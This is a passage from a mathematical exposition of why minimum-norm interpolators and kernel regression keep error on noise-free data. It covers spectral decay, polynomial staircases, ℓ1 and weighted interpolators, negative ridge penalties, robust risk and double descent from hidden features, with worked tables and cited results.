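| MNIST | Gaussian | 1.65 | 0.097 | 0.32 | 9 times as much |
| Superconductivity | Gaussian | 2.7 | 0.046 | 0.25 | 16 times as much |

The image classes were coded as +1 and −1, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ was added. Without a ridge penalty, the MNIST learning curve followed the noiseless slope at σ = 0, was flat for larger n at σ = 1, and lay between the two at σ = 0.5. On Fashion MNIST, the curves at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1 each fell and then flattened. The evidence is weaker with a tuned penalty. The MNIST curves appeared to follow the noisy rate, the Fashion MNIST curves showed only the noiseless rate, and the two predicted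 slopes for the superconductor data (0.25 and 0.20) were too close to tell apart.

The small values of r mean that these signals are barely concentrated in the strong directions. For Fashion MNIST, the estimates imply that the squared coefficients β_i² decay like i^(−0.04), so they are almost equal. For both Gaussian-kernel rows, the squared coefficients increase along the spectrum. In all four rows the idealised coefficient vector has infinite norm, so error bounds that contain ‖β‖² are uninformative for these tasks. The rates still imply that the noiseless error vanishes, though very slowly.

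The estimates are rough. Cui and colleagues chose by eye the range of directions over which a power law seemed to hold. Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, built a synthetic task with known exponents and found that reading them directly off the kernel matrix gave significant errors. They used two indirect measurements instead. For the first, they estimated κ at each n as one over the trace of the inverse kernel matrix, the trace that defined κ in the derivation of the retained share, and took a from the slope of κ against n. For the second, they took b − 1 from the slope of the test error.

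Simon and colleagues applied this method to MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), using a kernel that describes an infinitely wide convolutional neural network. The test error fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes with no sign of a plateau, and they needed no noise floor to fit it. Because they took b from the same curve, the fit does not independently test the exponent. It does show that these image tasks behave as almost noiseless at the sample sizes tried.

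### When the number of features grows with n

Now let p = γn, so that each new example brings γ new features, and keep s_i = i^(−a). When a is below 1, the total variance grows without limit as features are added, and the directions beyond the n-th always hold a fixed share of it. Writing κ = k·n^(−a) turns the budget equation into

∫₀^γ dx/(1 + kx^a) = 1,

which no longer contains n. The constant k depends only on a and γ. For equal coefficients the error share tends to k(1 − a)/γ^(1−a), which also does not depend on n.

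For a = 0.5 and γ = 4, the integral has a closed form and the equation becomes (2/k)(2 − ln(1 + 2k)/k) = 1. Its solution is k ≈ 2.595, so the share tends to 2.595/4, about 65%. Equal variances (a = 0) give 1 − 1/γ = 75%. This modest spectral decay therefore lowers the share by only about ten percentage points, and more data at the same ratio do not lower it further. The table shows the predicted share for four spectra at p = 4n.

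| Decay exponent a | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | Limit as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 65% | 65% |
| 1 | 35% | 21% | 0, at a logarithmic rate |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.012% | 0, like 1/n |

At a = 1 the error vanishes, but only in proportion to 1/ln n. With a million examples and four million features, about 15% of the null risk remains.

The plateau for a < 1 applies to signals spread over all directions. A signal confined to a few top directions is still learned, because κ = k·n^(−a) tends to zero while the variances of those directions stay fixed. For a = 0.5 and γ = 4, the amplification factor is about 1.41, and the error for a signal along the first direction falls from 6% of the null risk at n = 100 to 0.09% at n = 10,000. With a = 0, all directions have the same variance and κ does not shrink, so the error persists even for a signal confined to a few directions.

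### Kernels learn one polynomial degree at a time

Kernel regression on high-dimensional inputs shows a third pattern. Its feature space is infinite-dimensional from the start, but the spectrum depends on the input dimension d. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) note that classical error bounds guarantee a small fixed error only when the number of examples n is exponential in d. Modern problems often have d above 100 and n between 10⁴ and 10⁸, so the researchers asked what a kernel can learn when n is only a power of d.

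The inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, and the kernels depend only on the inner product of two inputs. This class includes the kernels that describe very wide, fully connected networks of any depth when training barely moves the weights. By symmetry, the principal directions are polynomials in the input coordinates, sorted by degree. About d^k/k! independent polynomials have degree k, and all share one eigenvalue, which for typical kernels is of order d^(−k). Each degree therefore has a total variance of order one, and the spectrum looks like a staircase whose steps get longer and lower as the degree increases.

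The position of κ on this staircase explains the result. Without a ridge penalty, κ equals the input variance that the fit does not capture, divided by n. Suppose n lies well above d^ℓ and well below d^(ℓ+1). The degrees above ℓ hold a constant amount of variance that n examples cannot capture, so κ is of order 1/n. The eigenvalue of degree ℓ, of order d^(−ℓ), is then far above κ, and that of degree ℓ + 1 is far below it. The fit learns every polynomial component up to degree ℓ and nothing beyond. The amplification factor tends to 1, because the learned directions number far fewer than n and the shares retained by the others are tiny. What remains is

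R ≈ ‖P_{>ℓ}f‖²,

the variance of the part of the target f that no polynomial of degree ℓ can express.

Ghorbani and colleagues proved both halves of this statement. Their lower bound covers any predictor built as a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the training inputs, even if the weights are chosen with full knowledge of the target. It holds for each individual target, not just for the worst one. The matching upper bound covers kernel ridge regression with any sufficiently small positive penalty, including penalties so small that the fit nearly interpolates. Misiakiewicz and Montanari state the theorem so that it also covers a penalty of exactly zero. Between the steps, the minimum-norm interpolator therefore does as well as any method based on such a kernel, and interpolation does not cause its remaining error.

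With d = 100, there are about 5,000 monomials of degree 2 and about 170,000 of degree 3. Consider a target whose variance is 50% linear, 30% quadratic and 20% cubic. Once n is well above 100, the noiseless error is about 50% of the null risk, and it drops to about 20% as n passes 5,000. It then stays there until n approaches 170,000, so a more than tenfold increase in data brings almost no improvement. The theorem describes the limit of large d, and at d = 100 the drops would be more gradual. Ghorbani and colleagues show that these kernels cannot beat the trivial prediction on a purely cubic target such as x₁³ − 3x₁ unless n is close to d³, even though this target depends on a single coordinate.

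The staircase does not describe the error near each step. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a separate formula for n close to d^ℓ/ℓ!, in which the higher-degree part of the signal acts as label noise and the error can rise to a peak before it drops.

The plateaus are high only if the target has substantial components of high degree. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* describes results for n of order d^γ, where γ is now the exponent of the dimension, and for targets with a smoothness index s relative to the kernel. Interpolation is inconsistent when s = 0, where the target need not be smooth, and when γ is a whole number, where the steps lie. For other γ and positive s it is consistent, but above a threshold in s it is no longer optimal. The staircase suggests that interpolation is consistent in these cases because an index s limits the variance of the degree-k component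 to order d^(−ks), so the first component that the fit misses, of degree ℓ + 1, shrinks as d grows.

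## Could another estimator, or a ridge penalty, remove the error?

Whether another method could avoid the noise-free error depends on what one knows about β besides the training data. If every direction of β is equally plausible, no method has a lower average risk than the minimum-norm interpolator. If one knows that most coefficients are zero, a different interpolator can recover β exactly from the same data. A ridge penalty adds no such knowledge and only changes the effective ridge κ. With clean labels, the best penalty can be positive, zero or negative, depending on where the signal lies in the spectrum.

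### When no method can do better

Draw β from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance (r²/p)I, which favours no direction, and use this distribution as the prior, the description of β before any data arrive. Clean labels restrict β to the vectors that satisfy Xb = y. Each of these is β̂ + z for some z in the null space of X. Since β̂ and z are perpendicular, the prior density at β̂ + z is proportional to

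exp(−p(‖β̂‖² + ‖z‖²)/(2r²)).

The term ‖β̂‖² is the same for every candidate, so the posterior (the prior updated on the data) is a Gaussian centred on β̂ with covariance (r²/p)Π. For any coefficient vector b that a method computes from the data, the expected excess risk is then

E[R(b) | X, y] = (b − β̂)ᵀΣ(b − β̂) + (r²/p) Tr(ΠΣ).

Only the first term depends on b, and it is zero at b = β̂. So no method has a lower average risk than β̂, even if it is nonlinear, does not fit the training data or uses the true covariance Σ. The argument holds for every n < p and every spectrum. The second term is the error found earlier for a signal with no preferred direction.

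The prior need not be Gaussian. If rotations leave it unchanged, β̂ + z and β̂ − z are equally likely given the data for every z in the null space of X, so the posterior mean is still β̂. With isotropic Gaussian features, the interpolator also has the lowest possible worst-case expected risk over all β of a given length, with no prior assumed. Its expected risk is the same for each of these vectors, so its worst case equals its average over them. Any other method has an average at least as high, and therefore a worst case at least as high.

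### The true coefficients also fit the data

The Bayesian argument concerns averages over many possible signals. For any one signal, some interpolator has no error, because β itself fits clean labels exactly. Muthukumar and colleagues prove a version of this that allows for noise. Among all vectors that fit the training labels, the lowest possible excess risk is

εᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹ε, with Z = XΣ^(−1/2),

where ε is the vector of label errors. The proof writes d = b − β, so that the constraint Xb = y becomes Xd = ε, and then finds the d with the smallest dᵀΣd. The signal has dropped out. With Gaussian features and p much larger than n, the expression is about σ²n/p, and without noise it is zero.

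Building this ideal interpolator requires knowing β and ε, so it can serve only as a benchmark. It shows that the noise-free error comes entirely from choosing the wrong exact fit, and the data alone cannot identify the right one.

### Sparse signals

In the earlier sparse problem, with 5,000 examples, 30,000 isotropic Gaussian features and 500 non-zero coefficients, the minimum-norm interpolator has 83% of the null risk even with noiseless labels. The exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, Σ_j |b_j| (the ℓ1 norm), recovers β exactly without using any information about which 500 coefficients are non-zero.

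To see why, move from β to another exact fit β + z. The ℓ1 norm changes by at least

(sum of |z_j| over the 29,500 irrelevant features) − (sum of |z_j| over the 500 relevant ones).

A typical null-space vector z has only about a sixtieth of its ℓ1 norm on the 500 relevant features, so adding it to β raises the ℓ1 norm. Exact recovery requires the ℓ1 norm to rise for every non-zero null-space vector, including the few concentrated on those 500 features, which is why the number of samples matters. The squared Euclidean norm changes by 2βᵀz + ‖z‖², and the first term dominates when z is small. Unless β is perpendicular to the whole null space, adding some small z therefore shortens β, because making thousands of zero coefficients slightly non-zero adds very little to the squared norm.

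For k non-zero coefficients and Gaussian inputs, a standard sufficient condition for exact recovery is n ≥ 2k ln(p/k) + 5k/4, which is about 4,700 samples here. The sharp threshold is lower. It is the minimum over t > 0 of

k(1 + t²) + (p − k) E[max(|g| − t, 0)²], with g a standard Gaussian variable,

or about 2,700 samples. The minimum-norm rule needs all 30,000.

The ℓ1 interpolator can lose this advantage when labels are noisy. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (Varma and Hassibi, 2025) computes limiting risks for isotropic features when 30% of the coefficients are non-zero and the signal has variance 1. With noise of standard deviation 0.3, the ℓ1 interpolator beats the minimum-norm one only for some values of n/p. At 0.7, it does much worse, because it fits the noise with a few large coefficients. For this reason, Muthukumar and colleagues combine the two methods, first estimating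 the sparse signal and then using a minimum-norm fit to spread the residual over many features.

### Weighted norms

Knowledge about β can also take the form of weights. Suppose β has mean zero and covariance proportional to a positive definite matrix Φ. The corresponding rule minimises bᵀΦ⁻¹b among the exact fits, which gives

b = ΦXᵀ(XΦXᵀ)⁻¹y.

If Φ is diagonal, this amounts to multiplying feature j by √Φ_jj and then taking the ordinary minimum-norm fit. In the two-feature example with training input (1, 1) and β = (2, 0), setting Φ_11 = 1 and Φ_22 = 0.01 changes the fit from (1, 1) to about (1.98, 0.02) and reduces the excess risk from 2 to about 0.0008.

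Oravkin and Rebeschini (2021), in *On Optimal Interpolation in Linear Regression*, find the best interpolator among those that are linear in the labels and may use X, Σ, Φ and the signal-to-noise ratio. As the noise goes to zero, their rule becomes the weighted fit above, so the best exact fit depends on the beliefs about β and not on the input covariance Σ. When noise dominates, the best rule minimises bᵀΣb, which keeps the fitted noise out of the high-variance directions. They also construct a case in which the minimum-norm interpolator is arbitrarily worse than their rule, but the gap comes from the minimum-norm interpolator's variance, so it arises only when the labels are noisy.

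Weighting the features can greatly reduce the risk in the sparse example. If the 500 relevant features get weight 1 and the others get weight 0.01, the risk formula for the rescaled features gives κ ≈ 0.055 and a risk of about 0.35% of the null risk, compared with 83% without weights. If the 500 features given weight 1 are all irrelevant, the risk rises to about 93% of the null risk.

Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, prove a theorem about this gap. The paper studies models that learn a sequence of tasks, but the theorem concerns a single noise-free task with isotropic features, n < p and a sparse β. It compares ridge regression, which penalises every coefficient equally, with a version that has a separate penalty for each coefficient. In this setting, ordinary ridge cannot get below 1 − n/p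 of the null risk even with the best λ, whereas separate penalties can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero, so the ratio of the two risks has no upper bound. The separate penalties may depend on which coefficients are non-zero, so the theorem shows how much that knowledge can help but not how to obtain it.

Karpel and Soudry also find that, for a fit that starts from zero, a single penalty is the best diagonal choice exactly when all coefficients have the same absolute size. Even then, a non-quadratic penalty can do better. Varma and Hassibi recall that when every coefficient is +1 or −1, the exact fit with the smallest maximum absolute coefficient recovers the signal from clean labels once n exceeds p/2. At n = 0.6p, the minimum-norm fit still leaves 40% of the null risk.

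Varma and Hassibi ask more generally which convex penalty, applied coefficient by coefficient, selects the best exact fit. With isotropic features, no noise and coefficients drawn independently from a smooth density f, the excess risk per unit of coefficient variance is at least

(1 − n/p)/I, where I = E[(f′/f)²]

is the Fisher information of the density, scaled to variance 1. The Gaussian density has I = 1, and the minimum-norm interpolator attains the bound. Every other density of the same variance has a larger I, which leaves room for a lower error. Sparse and ±1 coefficients have no smooth density at all, so the bound does not stand in the way of exact recovery.

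Varma and Hassibi also treat unequal feature variances for Gaussian coefficients. Without noise, the best penalty is the squared Euclidean length for any spectrum, which agrees with the posterior-mean argument.

### What a ridge penalty changes

With a ridge penalty λ, the effective ridge κ solves

Σ_i s_i/(s_i + κ) + nλ/κ = n,

and the noiseless risk is still approximately U × A, the unlearned signal times the amplification factor, both evaluated at the new κ. Solving for the penalty gives λ = κ(1 − (1/n) Σ_i ℓ_i), where ℓ_i = s_i/(s_i + κ) is the retained share. Its derivative with respect to κ is 1/A, so κ rises and falls with λ. A larger penalty increases the unlearned signal and reduces its amplification.

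The ridge penalty λ can also be negative. For p > n, the ridge objective then has no minimum, because it keeps falling as b moves farther along the null space of X. But the formula Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y still defines a usable estimator as long as XXᵀ + nλI is positive definite. This estimator shrinks the coefficients less than the minimum-norm interpolator does.

The sign of the best penalty follows from differentiating the risk. Let w_i = ℓ_i(1 − ℓ_i). Since s_i(1 − ℓ_i) = κℓ_i, the unlearned signal is U = κ Σ_i β_i²w_i, and the budget equation gives n/A = Σ_i w_i + nλ/κ. The derivative of the risk with respect to κ then has the same sign as

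(Σ_i β_i²w_iℓ_i)/(Σ_i β_i²w_i) − (Σ_i w_iℓ_i)/(Σ_i w_i + nλ/κ).

At λ = 0, both fractions are weighted averages of the retained shares. They differ only in that the first gives extra weight to directions with large coefficients.

If all β_i² are equal, the two fractions are equal at λ = 0 and the derivative there is zero. The second fraction is larger when λ is negative and smaller when λ is positive, so the risk falls until λ reaches zero and then rises. The best penalty is therefore exactly zero, in agreement with the Bayesian argument. If β_i² increases with s_i, the first fraction is larger than the second at every λ ≥ 0, so the risk rises with λ over that range and the best penalty is negative. If β_i² decreases with s_i, the first fraction is smaller than the second at every λ ≤ 0, so the risk falls with λ over that range and the best penalty is positive.

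In *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020), Wu and Xu analyse the sign of the best ridge penalty when n and p grow in proportion, and extend the analysis to weighted penalties.

For the earlier example with n = 100, ten directions of variance 1 and a thousand of variance 0.01, the formula gives the following risks for a signal of variance 1. The last column is A − 1, the extra risk from label noise per unit of σ².

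| Penalty λ | Effective ridge κ | Risk, signal in strong directions | Risk, signal in weak directions | Risk, equal coefficients | Noise cost per σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.046 | 0.035 | 0.0028 | 1.47 | 0.73 | 1.42 |
| −0.038 | 0.05 | 0.0036 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.20 |
| 0.010 | 0.112 | 0.0119 | 0.989 | 0.501 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.034 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.10 |

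When the signal lies in the strong directions, λ = −0.038 removes nearly two thirds of the error. The minimum error, 0.0028, is near λ = −0.046. At about λ = −0.049, XXᵀ + nλI stops being positive definite and the predicted risk becomes infinite. A negative penalty also amplifies noise, and at λ = −0.038 the estimator is worse than the interpolator once the noise variance exceeds about 1.6% of the signal variance.

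When the signal lies in the weak directions, the best penalty is positive but lowers the risk only from 0.990 to 0.989. A hundred examples cannot determine a thousand equally important coefficients, and changing the amount of shrinkage does not supply the missing information.

### How far a negative penalty can go

A negative penalty helps because the weak directions already act like a ridge penalty on the strong ones, with strength τ_10 = 0.1 in this example. A negative λ can cancel only part of this implicit penalty, because the smallest eigenvalue of the weak directions' part of XXᵀ, about 0.47nτ_10, limits how much it can cancel.

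If 100,000 weak directions share the same total variance, the eigenvalues of their part of the Gram matrix all lie within about 7% of nτ_10, and a negative λ can cancel much more of the penalty. At λ = −0.09, the predicted risk for a signal in the strong directions drops from 0.011 to 0.00012, while the risk from noise rises from 0.09σ² to 0.24σ². Tsigler and Bartlett identify this regime in their general bounds. A negative penalty can lower the bias without raising the variance much if the tail's total variance is an extremely large multiple of n times its largest eigenvalue.

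Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2018), in *Optimal ridge penalty for real-world high-dimensional data can be zero or negative*, came across the effect in biological data. They predicted ten clinical measurements in 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes, and estimated the error by cross-validation (repeatedly testing on held-out rats). With 50 randomly chosen genes, the error was lowest at a clearly positive penalty. With all the genes, the error for five of the ten measurements was lowest at the smallest penalty tried, and for four others the error near zero penalty was close to the minimum.

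They reproduced this in a simulation with 64 samples, in which every pair of features had the same weak positive correlation and every feature had the same coefficient, so the signal lay entirely along the strongest direction. The signal's variance was ten times that of the label noise. Above about 600 features, the best penalty was negative. At p = 1,000, it was −150 in their scaling, or about −2.3 in the scaling used here. Minimising the risk formula with noise included gives the same value. With isotropic features, the best penalty is λ = pσ²/(n‖β‖²), which is never negative and is zero for clean labels.

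Kobak and colleagues also trained on 64 handwritten digits from MNIST, expanded to 2,000 random features, with the digit's value as the label. The average risk was lowest at a penalty of about −80, or −1.25 in the present scaling. This average covers only the 80 of 100 training sets whose smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ was above 100. In the other 20, the risk rose sharply at some negative penalties as λ approached the value at which the matrix being inverted becomes singular. The safe range therefore depends on the training set, and anyone using a negative penalty has to check that eigenvalue first.

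*A Ridge Too Far* (Kim and Oh, 2025) recommends negative penalties when the signal lies in weak directions. This is compatible with the sign rule because the paper's setting is different. Its theory requires the sample covariance of the features to have full rank, which rules out p > n, and it measures improvement against a baseline that already shrinks too much. Under those conditions, no part of β lies outside the row space, and less shrinkage helps most in the directions that ordinary ridge shrinks most.

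### What one loses by not tuning

How much a non-negative penalty could improve on exact fitting has a simple upper limit. For every λ ≥ 0, κ is at least as large as without a penalty, so the unlearned signal U is at least as large too, and the amplification factor is never below 1. The risk at the best λ ≥ 0 is therefore at least the ridgeless U, and

ridgeless risk/best risk with λ ≥ 0 ≤ A,

where A is the ridgeless amplification factor. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* proves this bound for any signal and any level of label noise, with risk measured on new labels, and calls the ratio the cost of overfitting.

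In the example with ε = 0.01, A is 1.20, so even perfect tuning over non-negative penalties could not lower the risk by more than 17%, wherever the signal lies. For a power-law spectrum with exponent a = 2, A tends to 2, and tuning can at most halve the error. The bound depends only on the inputs, so one can calculate it without any labels. One does not even need to solve for κ, because the effective ranks give

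A ≤ 1/[(1 − k/n)(1 − n/(k + r_k))]

for any k < n with k + r_k > n. At k = 10, this gives 1.23 in the example, close to the true value.

The bound can be very loose for clean labels. With isotropic features and p = 1.1n, A is 11, but the best penalty is zero, so tuning gains nothing. Pure noise attains the bound, and clean signals come close to it when they lie in directions whose variance is far below κ, because the fit treats them much like noise. The bound also does not cover negative penalties. In the example, λ = −0.038 reduces the risk for a signal in the strong directions by a factor of 2.8, well above 1.20.

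With a small positive penalty, the model fits the training labels closely but not exactly (near-interpolation). The training error is then about (λ/κ)² times the error on new labels. In the example with the signal in the weak directions, at λ = 0.010, the training error is about 0.8% of the null risk, while the error on new inputs is still 98.9% of it, almost the same as with an exact fit.

The benefit of near-interpolation comes from noise. *Near-Interpolators* (Wang, Sonthalia and Hu, 2024) fixes the training error at a level below the noise variance, for a power-law spectrum and a β of bounded length. As n grows, the test error tends to a multiple of σ² that does not depend on the signal. Faster spectral decay makes fitting the noise more harmful. The theorem does not cover clean labels, because the noise variance is then zero and no positive training error lies below it. The paper also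 proves that the squared length of the fitted vector grows at least as fast as n^a, where a is the decay exponent. This growth comes from the noise, because the minimum-norm fit to clean labels is never longer than β.

### A ridge can help when inputs are perturbed

The conclusion that a positive penalty is useless for isotropic features and clean labels depends on how one measures the error. Donhauser and colleagues show in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) that a ridge penalty can lower the robust risk even when no label is wrong. The robust risk is the error after an adversary has slightly changed each new input in the most damaging way.

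A calculation with isotropic Gaussian features of variance 1 shows the mechanism. Let β have length 1, and let the adversary shift each new input by a vector of length h, in any direction that leaves the true output unchanged. The shift must be perpendicular to β, so it does damage only through the part of the fitted vector that is also perpendicular to β. This part consists of the stray coefficients from aliasing. If its squared length is T and the ordinary excess risk is R, the robust risk is

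E[(|x₀ᵀ(b − β)| + h√T)²] = R + 2h√(2/π)·√(RT) + h²T.

In the substitute problem of Cheng and Montanari, T = γℓ²R, where ℓ is the retained share common to all directions. The robust risk is therefore

R × (1 + 2√(2/π)·h√γ·ℓ + h²γℓ²).

At λ = 0, R is at its minimum, so a slight increase in the penalty barely changes it. But the factor in brackets starts to fall as soon as the penalty increases, because ℓ falls. So for every h > 0, some positive penalty improves the robust risk.

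At p = 4n and h = 0.4, the interpolator's robust risk is 102% of the null risk, which is worse than predicting zero. The best ridge penalty lowers it to about 96% but raises the ordinary risk from 75% to 82%. Inputs typically have length √p, so the shift that causes the high robust risk is tiny in comparison.

The calculation applies only to the minimum-norm interpolator and its ridge versions. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) criticises earlier work on the subject for the same limitation, since results for particular interpolators do not exclude others with better robustness. When the labels are linear and noise-free, the true β is such an interpolator. It fits every training example, and its robust risk is zero because the allowed shifts are perpendicular to it.

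## Why can noise-free data still produce a double-descent peak?

In double descent, a model gains parameters while the training set stays the same size, and its test error often falls at first, then climbs to a sharp peak near p = n, where the model first becomes able to fit every label, and then falls again. The usual explanation for the peak is label noise. According to *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), the model at the peak has only just enough freedom to match every noisy label, so a small change in the noise can change its predictions a great deal. The peak also appears with clean labels if they depend on features that the model lacks, because the part of the signal that those features carry then acts as label noise.

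When the model includes every relevant feature, its noise-free risk has no peak at p = n. With isotropic features, the risk is zero at p = n and, beyond that point, rises smoothly as (1 − n/p) times the null risk. However, each value of p on that curve corresponds to a different problem. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) points out that a plain linear model has no natural way to change the number of parameters without also changing the data distribution. One solution is to fix a problem with D relevant features and vary the number p that the model uses.

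### A hidden feature in place of noise

Take two independent features of variance 1 and true coefficients (1, 1). The only training input is (0.1, 1), so its noise-free label is 1.1. A model that uses only the first feature fits this label with the coefficient 1.1/0.1 = 11. This is 10 too large because the first feature, whose value is 0.1, must also account for the 1 that the omitted second feature contributed to the label. On new inputs the expected squared error is 10² + 1² = 101, against a null risk of 2. With both features, the minimum-norm fit is about (0.11, 1.09) and the error is about 0.80.

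The same thing happens with many features. Let all D features be independent standard Gaussians, and split β into an observed part β_O with p coefficients and a hidden part β_H. The hidden features contribute a sum to each label that is Gaussian, has variance ‖β_H‖² and is independent of everything the model sees. Fitting p features to clean labels is therefore exactly a regression with noise of variance σ² = ‖β_H‖². Belkin and colleagues use this to compute the expected risk for any choice of features. With clean labels it is

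‖β_H‖²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) for p ≤ n − 2,

‖β_O‖²(1 − n/p) + ‖β_H‖²(1 + n/(p − n − 1)) for p ≥ n + 2,

and it is infinite in between unless β_H = 0. This risk measures the distance to the full clean label, so it includes the hidden part, which no model using only these p features could predict.

### Random subsets of the features

If the p features are a random subset, they carry on average a share p/D of ‖β‖². Averaging the second formula over subsets gives

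‖β‖²[1 − (n/D)(2 − (D − n − 1)/(p − n − 1))],

which also equals ‖β‖²[1 − n/D + (n/D)(D − p)/(p − n − 1)]. The first part, 1 − n/D, is the risk of the full model. The rest is the cost of the hidden features. It shrinks with every feature added and reaches zero at p = D.

Hastie and colleagues prove the large-sample version in their Theorem 4 without assuming Gaussian features. They need independent, identically distributed features with mean zero, variance one and a finite moment of order slightly above eight. The number of hidden features makes no difference and may be infinite. If the observed features carry a share f of the signal variance r², the clean-label risk for γ = p/n > 1 tends to

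r²(1 − f) + r²f(1 − 1/γ) + r²(1 − f)/(γ − 1).

They call the first term misspecification bias, which is the signal that the model cannot express. The second is the ordinary bias of the minimum-norm fit, and the third is misspecification variance, the extra error from fitting the hidden signal as if it were noise. For γ < 1 the ordinary bias is zero and the misspecification variance is r²(1 − f)γ/(1 − γ). The table gives the finite-sample version of each term for D = 100, n = 40 and ‖β‖² = 1, using the formulas of Belkin and colleagues.

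| Features p | Misspecification bias | Bias | Misspecification variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.31 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 38 | 0.62 | 0 | 23.6 | 24 |
| 45 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| 60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 1.4 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

Once p exceeds n, the two bias terms always add up to 0.6, so the second descent comes entirely from the variance. Adding a feature moves its share of the signal from the first column to the second, because the 40 examples still determine only 40 directions. The model beats always predicting zero only when it has at least 71 features, and the full model performs best.

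Calling the third term variance is a matter of convention. Hastie and colleagues hold the observed features fixed and average over the hidden ones. If they also held the hidden features fixed, nothing random would remain, and the entire error would count as bias.

Belkin and colleagues plot the same case with a little label noise, σ² = 0.04. At p = 40 the hidden features contribute 0.6 to the effective noise, about 94% of the total, so most of the peak in that plot would remain without label noise.

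The peak requires D > n. With D = 30 relevant features and n = 40 examples, each added feature reduces the clean-label risk until it reaches zero at p = 30.

Rocks and Mehta (2022), in *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features*, hide the signal differently, by making each feature a random linear combination of the D inputs, so p can exceed D. With clean linear labels and D > n, the risk again diverges at p = n. For larger p, it is p(1 − n/D)/(p − n) times the null risk. At D = 100 and n = 40, the model with p = 100 does no better than predicting zero, and the risk approaches 0.6 of the null risk only as p goes to infinity. If the labels are a nonlinear function of the inputs, the variance of the nonlinear part adds to σ² in their formulas.

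A ridge penalty removes the peak here, although it does not help with isotropic features when none are hidden. The best penalty for noisy labels is λ = pσ²/(n‖β‖²). In this case, ‖β_H‖² replaces σ² and ‖β_O‖² replaces ‖β‖². With this penalty, the predicted risk in the example is 0.94 at p = 20, 0.87 at p = 40, 0.80 at p = 60 and 0.60 at p = 100, where the penalty is zero.

### When the best model has more features than samples

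Random selection suits features that are plentiful and individually weak, but the result changes if someone knows which features matter. Belkin and colleagues contrast random subsets with "prescient" selection, which adds features in decreasing order of β_j². For β_j² proportional to 1/j², with D = 100, n = 40 and clean labels, their formula gives a minimum risk of 0.048 at p = 22. The risk still peaks at p = 40 because the omitted features carry some signal. It then dips only to 0.19, at p = 45, before climbing to 0.6, or 60% of the null risk, at p = 100. The 78 features added after the minimum carry only 2% of the signal.

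Hastie and colleagues study the cases in between by letting the hidden share fall as (1 + γ)^(−a), where a larger a puts more of the signal in the early features. They prove that the best model has more features than samples whenever a ≤ 1 + 1/SNR, or a ≤ 1 for clean labels. They note that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, and with clean labels it is far from necessary. Minimising their formula on each side of the peak gives the following risks, as shares of the null risk.

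| Decay a | Best risk with p < n | Best risk with p > n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (no features) | 0.87 at γ = 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.84 at γ = 0.33 | 0.67 at γ = 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.59 at γ = 0.50 | 0.50 at γ = 1.55 |
| 5 | 0.23 at γ = 0.67 | 0.28 at γ = 1.2 |

The switch comes near a = 4, where the first n features already carry about 94% of the signal. In every row, the risk eventually rises again towards the null risk as γ grows, because new features add less and less signal while the n examples still determine only n directions.

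Dar and colleagues show the same dependence in a simulation with 32 noisy examples of a 128-dimensional input. When the chosen features spread the signal over all 128 coefficients, the overparameterised models did much better than the small models. The advantage was smaller when most of the signal lay in the first 20 features. When most of it lay in features 21 to 38, outside the high-variance features, the best model had fewer features than samples.

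### Hidden functions of the same input

The argument so far relies on the hidden features being statistically independent of the observed ones, but in many applications they are not. For example, the cubic term omitted from a polynomial model is a function of the model's own input, so there is no missing information that could act as random noise.

Belkin and colleagues cover this case with a Fourier model that contains no noise at all. The inputs are D equally spaced points on a circle and the features are D complex waves. A random set of about n points serves as training data, a random set of about p waves serves as the model, and the signal gives each wave the same expected squared coefficient, with a total of 1. Their Theorem 3 gives the limiting risk for p > n as

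1 − (n/D)(2 − p(1 − n/D)/(p − n)).

The last fraction should be (D − n)/(p − n), the value for random subspaces. The printed fraction is p/D times that. The fraction stands for the average reciprocal eigenvalue of an n × n matrix whose eigenvalues average p/D, so it cannot be below D/p. But at D = 1,024, n = 256 and p = 512, the printed fraction is 1.5, while D/p is 2 and the corrected fraction is 3. With the correction, the Fourier risk equals the large-size limit of the Gaussian formula. For the same D and n, the risk is 4.9 at p = 300, 1.25 at p = 512 and 0.75 at p = 1,024. Belkin and colleagues also simulated this case, with one random signal and ten draws of the points and waves, and the curve had the same shape as in the Gaussian model.

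So what amplifies the hidden waves, if not randomness in the labels? Transtrum, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *eGAD! double descent is explained by Generalized Aliasing Decomposition*, answer without assuming any noise distribution. Write X_O and X_H for the observed and hidden columns of the training data, and X_O⁺ for the pseudoinverse of X_O. The fitted coefficients are

β̂ = X_O⁺X_Oβ_O + X_O⁺X_Hβ_H.

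The second term arises because the fit aliases hidden signal into the coefficients of observed features. Its size is at most ‖X_O⁺‖ · ‖X_H‖ · ‖β_H‖, where ‖X_O⁺‖ is one over the smallest non-zero singular value of X_O.

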